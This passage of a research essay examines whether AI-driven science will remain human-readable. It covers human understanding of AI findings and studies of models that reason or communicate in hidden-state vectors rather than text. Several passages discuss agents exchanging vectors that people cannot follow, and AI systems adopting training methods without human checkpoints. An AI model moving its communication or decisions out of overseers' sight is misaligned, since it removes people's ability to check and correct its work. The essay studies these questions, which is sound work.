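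If Jimenez and colleagues are right, machines could do science without first inventing a medium of their own. But learning from language is different from reasoning in it, and a model might reach conclusions in its activations that it has no good words for. Jimenez and colleagues themselves expect that somebody will have to translate machine discoveries into terms human scientists can recognise. Friston and colleagues raise another doubt. When other researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to write prompts for language models, the agents often produced nonsense strings of English letters, and the models responded to them in ways that had little to do with English.

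Prose can also hide logical relations that a machine would otherwise handle well. Suppose one laboratory reports that exactly one of the proteins A and B is active, a second reports the same of B and C, and a third of A and C. No combination satisfies all three reports, so a reader has to decide which fits best. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested models on puzzles built from inconsistent constraints like these. One answer satisfied more of the constraints, while another satisfied fewer but was closer to what biologists would expect. When the constraints were stated directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the better-supported answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the same constraints were written as scientific reports, Claude Opus 5 often chose the answer that biologists would expect. GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed less, and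 the differences were not statistically significant.

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), from researchers at Amazon and Imperial College London, tested language models on a wider range of material and found similar trouble. Its seven tasks, such as identifying arguments and writing rebuttals, used research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals. Even frontier models that reasoned well in general struggled with arguments specific to a field. Training that took the models explicitly through the steps of an argument improved their performance substantially, so the weakness may not last.

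Neither study gives a reason for machines to stop using public records. The models in Zeevi and colleagues' experiment did best with explicit constraints, which people can read as easily as prose. The results support King's preference for formal languages more than they support the use of a private medium.

### Copying without drift

Another advantage of records made of discrete symbols is that small errors don't accumulate. Suppose 100 people copy a measurement in turn, each from the previous copy, and each adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors combine to a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. Now suppose the measurement can only be 0 or 1, and every copyist rounds it to the nearer value before passing it on. A copy goes wrong only if its error exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction, which is five standard deviations and happens about three times in ten million. The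 chance of a mistake anywhere in 100 copies is about three in 100,000. Letters have the same advantage, because the next copyist can still recognize a slightly smudged "e".

Computers store the numbers in a vector as binary digits and can already copy them perfectly, so text has less of an advantage than it first seems to. The danger is that each model in a chain could interpret a vector slightly differently and pass on its own version, so that the meaning drifts. A reader is more likely to notice an error in text, because most misspellings of a word are not themselves words, while a list of 4,000 activations with one wrong number looks like any other list. Friston and colleagues also favour discrete concepts, with only as much detail as accuracy requires, partly because systems could then pick up knowledge from others quickly.

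Machines therefore have good reason to keep important findings in symbols, though not necessarily symbols that people know. A community of AI systems could invent an error-correcting code with a million terms, which no human would be able to read.

### Telescopes, clinics and regulators

An AI system that studies the physical world has to draw its evidence from the same world as human scientists, and often from the same equipment. Ting and colleagues argue that the pace of discovery in astronomy depends mainly on what astronomers can observe, because breakthroughs come when new observations, from instruments such as the James Webb Space Telescope, don't match existing theory. An AI with a theory of galaxies that humans couldn't read would still have to test it on images that human astronomers could examine.

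Access to the data will not be enough to keep science common if people lose the skill to collect it. Ting and colleagues worry that astronomers who delegate too much to AI may become worse at devising and judging new methods of observation. Hutchins warned more generally that the skills cognitive tools displace may atrophy. The argument for shared records also applies unevenly across science. A company with its own self-driving laboratory can keep its data private, and pure mathematics does not depend on observations, though formal proofs offer it a common format.

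Most medical findings also have to pass through people before anyone can use them. Suppose an AI system designs a drug. Chemists need its structure to make it, an ethics committee needs a protocol for the trial, a regulator needs the results, and a doctor needs to know the dose and the side effects. People can read all of these records, but none of the records has to explain why the drug works. Doctors have long prescribed metformin without a full explanation of how it works, and people could likewise use the new drug without knowing why the AI system chose it.

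Human control at these points is also a choice that institutions could reverse. Jimenez and colleagues recommend that any physical experiment an AI system initiates require explicit human authorisation, with a log of who gave it. They admit that nobody has worked out an effective interface for this in a working laboratory. Publishers have been firmer about authorship, and broadly agree that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot answer for the results. Some findings never reach such a checkpoint. If AI systems found a better way to train their successors, they could use it inside a data centre without first persuading a doctor or an editor.

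### Records that only software can read

The strongest objection is that a record can be public without people being able to read it. Machines may need records to criticise, copy and combine findings, but files that only machines can open would serve all these purposes. Popper accepted a version of this. He imagined a computer printing books of logarithms that nobody ever reads, and counted their contents as objective knowledge as long as somebody could in principle decipher them.

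Science already has many records that people can't use unaided. King observes that modern instruments produce more data than humans alone could feasibly analyse. A human DNA sequence is about three billion letters long and would fill a million pages at 3,000 letters a page. Anyone can read the letters but would learn little that way, so biologists use programs that find the genes in a sequence and match them with related genes in a database. Many of these programs grew out of the statistical methods that King dates to the 1990s.

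For some questions, these programs restore nearly everything a reader needs. Sickle-cell disease results from a one-letter change in the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Software can find that letter among three billion, and a biologist can then explain that the altered protein molecules stick together when short of oxygen and bend the blood cells out of shape. Height is much harder to explain because geneticists have linked it to about 12,000 variants, most with tiny effects. A program can list all the variants and add up their effects to predict height fairly well, but the list does not explain how most of them make people taller or shorter.

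A good concept can make an otherwise unreadable record understandable, as collider data show. When protons collide in the Large Hadron Collider, the detectors produce more electrical signals than any physicist could interpret by eye. Software uses these signals to work out which particles emerged, along with their energies and directions. If two photons with energies E₁ and E₂ and an angle θ between them came from the decay of one particle, that particle's mass is m = √(2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)), in units where the speed of light is 1. For example, two photons of 62.5 gigaelectronvolts each, moving in opposite directions, give a mass of 125 gigaelectronvolts. In 2012 physicists plotted the masses calculated from many pairs of photons and found a small bump near 125 on a smoothly falling curve. The bump was part of the evidence for the Higgs boson, and a student can follow the graph. But the software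 could produce the graph only because physicists already had the concept of mass and knew how to calculate it from photons.

Software cannot restore data that nobody recorded. Bunches of protons cross in the detectors up to 40 million times a second, too often for the experiments to record every crossing, so automatic filters select a few thousand at most and discard the rest. The discarded data may include evidence of an unexpected particle. Software can also be lost. JADE, a German collider experiment, stopped taking data in 1986, and physicists who wanted to reanalyse its results in the 1990s first had to revive its old programs.

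AI systems might record their findings in files that, like raw collider signals, people could read only through another program. If that program were a neural network, people could not follow its translation step by step, but they could still test it. Collider physicists run their software on simulated collisions whose contents they already know and check whether it finds the right particles. People could similarly test the translation program on findings they already understood, though success on those would be weak evidence that it could translate a finding unlike any of them.

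## The case that results will be correct and public but not understood

Geneticists can read the full list of 12,000 variants linked to height, but they can't explain how most of them work. Some writers expect much of AI science to end up like that list. Machines would add correct results to a public record, so science would remain shared, but human understanding of the results would fall behind.

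*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that scientists may end up with theories that predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy but that no human can understand. Scientists could use such a theory, but they could not argue about it, extend it or tell when it had stopped working. Evans and Duede write in *After science* that people's ability to control nature is already starting to outpace their understanding of it, and that in some cases control seems possible without any understanding. They fear that scientists who gain less understanding from their work will lose some of the curiosity that leads them to new questions.

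Predicting that understanding will lag is different from claiming that it should keep up. A drug company might expect its chemists to understand less each year and see nothing wrong with that as long as the drugs worked. A mathematician might think understanding is the whole point of her subject, yet expect it to keep up without special effort.

### Results that came before explanations

*Starting at Go*, an article on AlphaFold, compares the system's predictions with Kepler's laws. Kepler found that T² = a³, where T is the time a planet takes to go round the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's. Jupiter's distance is 5.2, so its year lasts √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years. The rule gave the right answer, but Kepler could not derive it from anything deeper. Newton later derived T² = 4π²a³/(GM), where M is the mass of the central body and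 G is a constant of nature. This version also works for the moons of Jupiter, and an astronomer who times one of them can calculate Jupiter's mass. Newton's theory also implies that Kepler's rule is slightly wrong, because the planets pull on one another. AlphaFold's users are still at Kepler's stage. They can predict the shapes of proteins, but nobody has extracted general principles from the predictions.

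Such gaps are common in the history of science, and some close. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and doctors used them long before quantum mechanics explained them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives two more examples from medicine. Surgeons used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without one. An effective dose of lithium is not far below a poisonous one, so doctors check the level in the patient's blood against a safe range learned from experience.

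These cases show that people can use a result for decades before they explain it, but not that AI will widen the gap. Heidari and Mohseni expect it to widen because machines may verify findings faster than people can absorb them. Suppose a field verifies 100 findings a year and its members understand 80 of them. With AI, it verifies 1,000 a year and they understand 160. The share they understand has fallen from 80% to 16%, but the number has doubled. So people could understand the world better than ever even while understanding a smaller share of new findings. A falling share becomes dangerous if a great deal depends on the unexplained findings, or if people lose the ability to explain new ones.

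### What science is for

In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), four groups of scientists disagreed about the answer. Writing for one group, Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind and Samuel Gershman of Harvard asked whether it would be satisfactory for AI systems to understand nature without making that understanding accessible to people. They thought it might be fine for engineering, but in basic science they would insist on human understanding even if AI had no technical limitations. They accepted that AI might someday represent aspects of nature that people cannot, but even then they wanted scientists to extract as much insight as possible.

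Heidari, a computer scientist, and Mohseni, a philosopher, turn this position into rules. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains why, and argue that people who relied on it would have knowledge but would have lost the understanding that science exists to provide. They assume that AI does the main work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people do, so their argument doesn't depend on flaws that developers might fix. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values. "Collective" means that no individual has to understand everything, as long as the understanding is spread among people who can check and contest one another's claims. "Durable" means that each generation of researchers passes on the ability to understand, because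 an archive of results isn't enough.

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three dimensions. Suppose an AI system finds that a drug prevents a cancer. Comprehension is the ability to explain the claim and its assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention is the ability to continue this kind of research if the system is withdrawn. They think that people can often still comprehend what AI produces, and that heavy reliance on it is more likely to erode the other two.

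A two-part test follows for deciding when researchers may delegate a task to AI. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. (By Heidari's own disclosure, Claude suggested the wording of the test. Her rules allow this if the authors can defend what they publish.)

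How much of a task AI can take over without loss of understanding depends on which part of the task requires it. In a review of a well-organised literature, that is mainly the synthesis, so software can find and screen the papers. An ethnographer's method is her relationship with the people she studies, so having AI conduct the interviews would change the research itself. Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before asking a chatbot, so Heidari and Mohseni would mostly test the outcome. Examiners, reviewers and audiences at talks can find out whether the researcher can defend the work without AI.

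The second half of the test is more controversial. In Binz and colleagues' collection, Eric Schulz and his co-authors ask why anyone should stop an AI system from choosing its own topics if it has a record of choosing fruitful ones and stays within ethical and legal guidelines. Heidari and Mohseni answer by comparing the choice to an election. Even if a machine could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and choose. The comparison is most persuasive for large funding decisions and less so for choosing which of 5,000 similar molecules to test next. Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices as long as people keep control of the standards and can overrule those choices.

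### Labels for the scientific record

Heidari and Mohseni propose distinguishing verified findings from understood ones to keep track of the gap between them. They follow the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who holds that science progresses when people understand more. On his account, a verified finding is only potential progress until people understand it, whereas on another account science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so every correct result counts. Verification also doesn't make a finding certain. A successful replication shows that a result is robust, and a program that checks a formal proof shows only that the formal statement follows, if the checker is sound.

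Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules. A paper that reports an AI-found result would state whether any human can explain why it holds. Anyone who relied on an unexplained finding in an argument would say so. Funders would pay for work to understand verified findings, and institutions would give researchers credit for it. That work would start with findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people choose to pursue.

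The rule about dependence matters because one argument can rely on many unexplained findings. If it needs 20 of them to be correct, and each has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Labeling the findings would not make them more reliable, and people also make mistakes about findings they think they understand. But if the argument's prediction failed, researchers would know from the labels which premises nobody had been able to examine properly.

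A two-way label is crude, however, because understanding comes in degrees, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. Krenn's colleagues can read and simulate the detector designs that they can't explain, so they understand those designs better than a patient understands lithium. The labelling rule also leaves open Lawler's question of how many people need access to an explanation. If only one specialist could explain a result, its authors could truthfully report that a human can explain it, but the community would lose the explanation when she retired. Authors could avoid this by stating what people can and can't yet do with the result, such as predict the effect of a small change to a detector.

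### Slower science and lost lives

Human participation may lead to deaths by delaying treatments. If AI working alone could find a treatment that would save 10,000 people a year, a six-month delay would result in 5,000 more deaths.

Heidari and Mohseni's main reply is that patients don't have to wait for an explanation. A treatment that works in clinical trials could go into use labelled "verified but not yet understood" while researchers tried to explain it. This is a good answer to the fear that their rules would keep useful drugs off the market. Research done after a treatment is in use can also save lives. Certain anaesthetics cause a dangerous rise in temperature in a few patients. In 1960, doctors in Australia described a family in which ten people had died after anaesthesia, which suggested an inherited cause. Researchers later traced most cases to a gene that controls the release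 of calcium in muscle, so hospitals can now test relatives and give them other drugs. Researchers did this without a complete theory of anaesthesia, which supports Heidari and Mohseni's priority for findings whose failure would do serious harm.

The reply is less convincing about delays in the research itself. Heidari and Mohseni want a named person to be responsible for each question, researchers to understand a method before they adopt it, and students to do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. If AI is as capable as they assume, each of these requirements could slow the search for cures. They admit that explaining results that already work takes time away from finding new ones.

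For emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni propose a separate track on which AI could do both the investigation and the interpretation, while people would still set the direction. The stakes would have to be exceptional, stakeholders or their representatives would have to approve the exemption democratically, researchers would have to disclose it, and the results would get priority for later explanation. But Heidari and Mohseni give no threshold for "exceptional". Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so oncologists could claim the exemption for most of their work. If they got it, the requirement that people understand results would lapse across much of medicine. If they didn't, lives would still be lost to the delay. Whether human understanding justifies those deaths depends on how much time human participation adds, which nobody has measured.

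### Experts, machines and forgotten skills

A chemist who uses a mass spectrometer may know little about its electronics, and she trusts colleagues for much of the rest. Heidari and Mohseni accept this because somebody in the community understands the parts she doesn't, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, there is nobody to ask. This difference is real, but the requirement that somebody understand the result is more modest than it first sounds. A small group of specialists could satisfy it while everyone else took the result on trust, as most people already do with most of science.

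But a critic might ask why those specialists have to be human. AI systems can generate, explain and criticise scientific claims, so perhaps the community should count them as members and their understanding as part of its own. Part of Heidari and Mohseni's reply is true by definition, since machines can't meet an aim of human understanding. Their stronger argument is that a society can't govern what it does with science if only its machines understand the science. They also point out that AI systems cannot at present answer for their claims as scientists do, and that somebody has to check, without depending wholly on AI, whether the systems are reliable and pursue human ends.

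They concede that this need for a check would matter less if someone verifiably solved the problem of aligning AI with human values. Their case would then rest mostly on the beliefs that understanding is good in itself and that people should govern themselves. Someone who cared only about cures would then have little reason to object to science that only machines understood.

Scientists often lose understanding even without AI. Few, for example, could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when individuals gave up such tasks in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers. Earlier tools also automated only particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole research cycle, including the criticism that people would otherwise use to catch its mistakes. Their example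 is the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by having a computer check more cases than anybody could survey. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof might use a strategy that no human had understood.

Understanding doesn't always pass to somebody else, as the physicists who had to revive the JADE software found. But the second difference holds up well, because a community that delegates its criticism may not notice what it has lost. There is some early evidence that relying on AI weakens skills. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at debugging than those who learned without it, and they saved no significant time. One study of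 programmers learning one tool can't show what will happen to a scientific field over a generation, but it suggests that the losses would begin in training.

### Whether reliability is enough

Some philosophers deny that anybody needs to understand an AI system, or the reasons for its output, before science can properly rely on it. Their debate grew out of a problem about teamwork. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that modern research depends on trust because team members can't check all of one another's work. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, since a colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted her, while someone whose rope breaks can only be disappointed. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if they can trust a responsible person who does, but Koskinen argues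 that no such person exists for a deep neural network.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample, because researchers have tested its predictions against experiments. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system only if trustworthy researchers have properly tested it and shown empirically that it is reliable in the context in question. Scientists would then trust the people who tested the network, and no one would have to understand how it works.

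A related theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm consistently produces scientifically valid results, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. *From understanding to justifying* applies this theory to forensic evidence. It looks for signs of reliability in how people design, develop, use and maintain an algorithm and its data, so a good score on one test would be only part of the evidence.

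The restriction to a context is important. Berkeley Lab reports that its researchers regard AlphaFold's predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses that scientists should confirm by experiment. The predictions leave out some features of a protein's environment, and the same sequence of amino acids can form more than one crystal structure. Ortmann's argument allows for this, since nobody would have established the system's reliability for the cases it handles badly. But researchers can only decide to run new tests if they know they have moved into a new context. An astronomer can work out from Newton's theory when to expect Kepler's rule to fail, but she would get much less warning from a record of successful predictions.

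Ortmann disagrees with Heidari and Mohseni less than it seems. He asks when scientists may rely on an AI system, while they ask what science should achieve and accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) identifies three claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if scientists can derive them from established principles, and that scientific knowledge can never be strongly opaque. Anyone who accepts Ortmann's argument can keep the first claim and reject another, though scientists would still need to find the principles behind protein folding.

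People can keep some control of a system without understanding it completely. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) treats scientists' control over their research as a matter of degree. It adapts two conditions from the ethics of automated systems. The system must respond verifiably to the relevant human reasons, and how it makes decisions must connect to what some of the people involved understand. A biologist who knows which proteins AlphaFold handles badly meets the second condition better than one who knows only its average score, though neither could explain its weights.

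*Scientific slop* points out that biologists around the world adopted AlphaFold without any ethics panel asking whether protein-structure prediction should remain a human task. They did protest when its developer restricted access to AlphaFold 3, because the restriction made results harder to reproduce. This is evidence for the forecast, since it suggests that scientists will use accurate systems whether or not they understand them. It does not show whether they should, and the same biologists may want an explanation of folding as much as anyone.

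### Illusions of understanding

Labels will work only if scientists can tell what they understand. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes experiments that give reason to doubt they can. In one, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, though they had no basis for this. In others, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI's help overestimated what they knew.

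Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, expect AI to encourage three such illusions among scientists. The first is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something more deeply than they do. Accurate predictions can produce this illusion. For example, a program that forecast rain by counting umbrellas might be accurate, but anyone who took it for an explanation of rain would have the causes backwards. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI system has no point of view, or represents every point of view, when it reflects its developers and its training data.

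The last two illusions could affect a whole field even if each member used AI competently. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers used more questionnaires and observed behaviour less, because questionnaires are easier to run online. Messeri and Crockett worry that researchers will similarly favour questions that suit AI, until "we produce more but understand less". Heidari and Mohseni cite later research that associates AI use with a narrower range of topics across science, though this association doesn't establish that AI caused the narrowing. Most of the experiments on illusions tested members of the public or students, not scientists working in their own fields. Specialists may judge their own understanding more accurately in their fields, but Messeri and Crockett argue that they too overestimate its depth.

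A simple way to expose the first illusion is to ask people to explain what they think they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. Most people lowered their ratings after trying. Heidari and Mohseni's oral examinations would put researchers through much the same exercise, and an author who had to explain an AI-found result to a sceptical colleague might change its label. The examinations would not reveal a hypothesis that the whole field had overlooked, because the examiners would have overlooked it too.

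## Do AI systems gain by exchanging vectors instead of text?

A scientist can explain an AI system's result to a sceptical colleague only if the system reported it in a form the scientist can read. People can also read the messages AI agents send one another, because deployed systems coordinate only through natural language, according to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026). If agents worked better by exchanging vectors, developers would have a strong reason to let them, but people would then lose their easiest way of following the work. Whether agents would work better depends on what information a model loses when it puts its internal representation into words, and on whether another model could use that information.

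### From a hidden state to a word

Before a language model chooses its next token, it computes a vector of activations called the hidden state. It multiplies this vector by a table that has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The softmax function then converts each score z into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over the vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds only that token to the text.

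Suppose the hidden state has just two numbers, 2 and 1, and the vocabulary has three words. If the row for "rain" is (1, 0.5), its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. Rows of (0.5, 1) for "snow" and (0, −1) for "sun" give scores of 2 and −1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 61%, 37% and 2%. If the software picks "rain", a reader of the text can't tell that "snow" had a 37% chance. Many other hidden states would have produced the same word.

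A token carries at most about 17 bits, and the earlier calculation showed that a hidden state has room for almost 4,000 times as many. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious estimate in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*. They assume that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, and calculate that reasoning in hidden states can be 236 to 471 times as efficient as reasoning in text, depending on model size. Their figures imply that each number in a hidden state carries about 1.6 bits, a tenth of the 16 bits used to store it.

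All these figures are upper limits on what a message could convey. A token that a reader expected with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so "rain" conveys only 0.7 bits to somebody who already knew the odds. A vector can fall much further below its limit. A model computes its hidden state from its weights and the text it has processed, so a copy of the model given the same text will compute the same hidden state. Sending the vector to that copy gives it no new information, though it may save some computation. The vector can inform the receiver only if the receiver is able to use it and the sender has either processed text the receiver hasn't or learned something different in training.

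### Reasoning in hidden states

Researchers first tried replacing text with vectors inside a single model. Language models solve hard problems better if they write out their reasoning step by step (a chain of thought). In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argued that most words in such a chain only make it fluent, while a few require difficult planning. They also cited brain scans in which people's language areas stayed largely inactive during reasoning tasks. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's hidden state, which is a vector, back in as the next input instead of choosing a word.

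Coconut begins with a model that reasons in writing. Training then replaces the first written step with hidden states, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps are left. At each stage the model learns only to predict the remaining text, so the training doesn't specify what the hidden states should contain.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One of their tests, ProsQA, consists of invented logic puzzles in which the model has to find a chain of "every X is a Y" statements linking an individual to a category. GPT-2 did better on these puzzles with Coconut than with written reasoning. Hao and colleagues suggested that a hidden state can keep several possible next steps open, like rain and snow in the weather example, so the model can explore many paths at once and gradually drop the bad ones.

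Other researchers repeated the experiment and got similar scores. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that Coconut solved 96.3% of the ProsQA puzzles, compared with 77.7% for written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Coconut solved 34.2%, compared with 42.0% for written reasoning.

The explanation for those scores has less support. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped the models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. On ProsQA and a simpler logic test, the models that reasoned in hidden states almost always gave the same answer even if they skipped the reasoning entirely. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps to reach their final answer. The researchers then trained models on the same data to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after hidden-state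 reasoning. On the logic tests, hidden-state reasoning was hardly any better than answering immediately, so Coconut's apparent advantage over immediate answers probably came from its training. On arithmetic, the models did use their hidden states, but written reasoning was 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points more accurate.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe could also read much of what the hidden states contained. They multiplied each one by the model's output table, as the model does when it chooses a word, and looked at the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top token was 30 for one hidden state, 40 for a later one, and 70, the answer, for one after that. Among the arithmetic problems that the models got right, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a complete expected solution in 65% to 93% of cases. They had much less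 success with wrong answers. People could not read these hidden states directly, but could usually translate them. That is encouraging, though the models had learned from solutions written in ordinary steps, so their reasoning was unlikely to take an unfamiliar form.

A successor to Coconut called CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a version that reasons in writing. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's arithmetic tests with GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2%, compared with 41.6% for written reasoning, and generated 12 tokens per problem instead of 31. With a newer model of a billion weights, CODI was slightly less accurate than written reasoning, at 56.0% compared with 59.4%, but still used less than half as many tokens. So reasoning in hidden states can take less computation without much loss of accuracy, at least for small models and easy problems.

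It is less clear whether the approach scales. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both methods only on models of up to four billion weights, which is small by current standards. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has greatly improved written reasoning. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) cites two attempts to use it on hidden-state reasoning in mathematics and logic, and neither produced significant gains. In one, the researchers attributed the failure to the lack of intermediate tokens for the training method to act on. *The Weight of Silence* itself claims success in chess, so the difficulty may not be permanent.

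Another way to improve written reasoning is to let a model try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) tried this with Coconut and found that right and wrong reasoning produced hidden states too similar to tell apart reliably. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that hidden states also accumulate noise from step to step, so errors can build up. Choosing a word, like the copyist's rounding to 0 or 1, removes small errors along with detail.

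### Passing on a model's working memory

Most systems that pass vectors between models use the key-value cache, a model's working memory of what it has read. At each layer, the model stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, then adds in the value in proportion to that relevance. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 1,024 numbers in each key and value, so its cache contains 36 × 2 × 1,024 = 73,728 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 1,000-token message takes up about 147 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. Agents in the same data centre could easily exchange messages of this size, but they would be expensive for a scientific archive to keep.

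When one agent writes to another, the receiver normally builds its own cache by reading the message. LatentMAS, a system designed by Zou and colleagues, gives the receiver the sender's cache instead. Its simplest form uses four copies of one model, instructed to act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question and reasons in hidden states, usually for 40 to 80 steps. It doesn't need Coconut's special training because a fixed matrix converts each hidden state into something that resembles a normal input. The system then puts the planner's cache in front of the critic's and repeats this handoff until it reaches the solver, the only agent that writes text.

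Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS, in which agents exchange vectors, with the same agents exchanging text, on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. LatentMAS scored 2.8% higher on average, or 4.6% higher when specialists reported to a summariser. It was also about four times as fast. The gains were uneven. On GSM8K, the four-billion-weight version scored 88.2% with vectors and 89.8% with text. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the eight-billion-weight version scored 56.7% with vectors and 53.3% with text, a difference of one problem. LatentMAS took 688 seconds on that test and the agents exchanging text took 2,808, but a single copy of the model took only 421 and scored 50%. Much of the time LatentMAS saved was therefore overhead from using several agents.

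In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues connect two different models using a method called C2C. Both models read the same question, then a trained converter translates the first model's cache and adds the result to the second model's, layer by layer. Gates can exclude layers where this does not help. In the main tests, the second model was a tiny one with 0.6 billion weights. Its average accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher with C2C than when the first model wrote it an analysis of the question. C2C was also faster in one timing test, taking 0.45 seconds per question compared with 1.6 for text, because the first model no longer had to write 80 tokens.

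Much of C2C's gain does not depend on using a different model. Fu and colleagues trained the receiver alone, and it averaged 41.5% over four benchmarks. It averaged 46.4% when a converter connected it to a copy of itself and 48.0% when a converter connected it to a different model. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore appeared when the other model contained no information that the receiver lacked. The text version may also have been at a disadvantage, because it relied on prompts while the converter had been trained on 500,000 examples.

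### What the receiving model uses

Sending a receiver the wrong message is a good way to test whether it uses the message's content. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran this test on LatentMAS and two other systems. They began with a task the receiver could not do alone. The sender read four invented facts, each pairing a nonsense name with a nonsense word. The receiver saw only a question about which name went with a given word, along with four possible answers.

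Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly when it received the correct cache from LatentMAS. When the sender had been given irrelevant facts instead, Qwen3-8B got about 24% right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. When Cheng and colleagues gave it the cache from a different question, it usually chose the answer that fitted that cache, so it was evidently using the cache's contents.

The other two systems passed on much less. KVComm sends the cache from only some of the model's layers, and C2C sends it through a converter. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text.

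| System | Correct facts in the cache | Irrelevant facts in the cache | Facts in the prompt as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 24% | 99.8% |
| C2C | 23% | 21% | 99.8% |

Cheng and colleagues tested only one released version of C2C, which its designers had built for models that read the same text. Its failure here therefore does not show that converters can't pass on new facts. The last column was meant to check that the questions were answerable, not to compare text with vectors. But its results do mean that LatentMAS's perfect score is not evidence that a cache conveys facts better than a sentence does.

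Cheng and colleagues then tested ordinary benchmarks, in which the receiver sees the whole question, and found that the receiver did about as well with another question's cache as with the right one. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K in both cases. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered its score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache but made little use of the question-specific information in it. In all the Qwen3 models they tested, the benefit of having the right cache was smaller than the 2.8-point gain Zou and colleagues reported. This is what one would expect if a sender adds little when the receiver is a copy of the same model and has read the same question.

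*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports a similar test of LatentMAS with more mixed results. On a set of competition-level mathematics problems, messages raised the score of the four-billion-weight model by 15 points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the content of the right message accounted for the other 6.7. With the eight-billion-weight model, 8.1 of the 10 points gained came from having any message. These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so larger tests could easily change the results. Vectors may still convey something useful when a problem is hard enough. But Zhang and Emu also mention research in which a compressed cache did as well as a full one or better, which would be surprising if success depended on the number of bits sent.

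### Copies, relatives and converters

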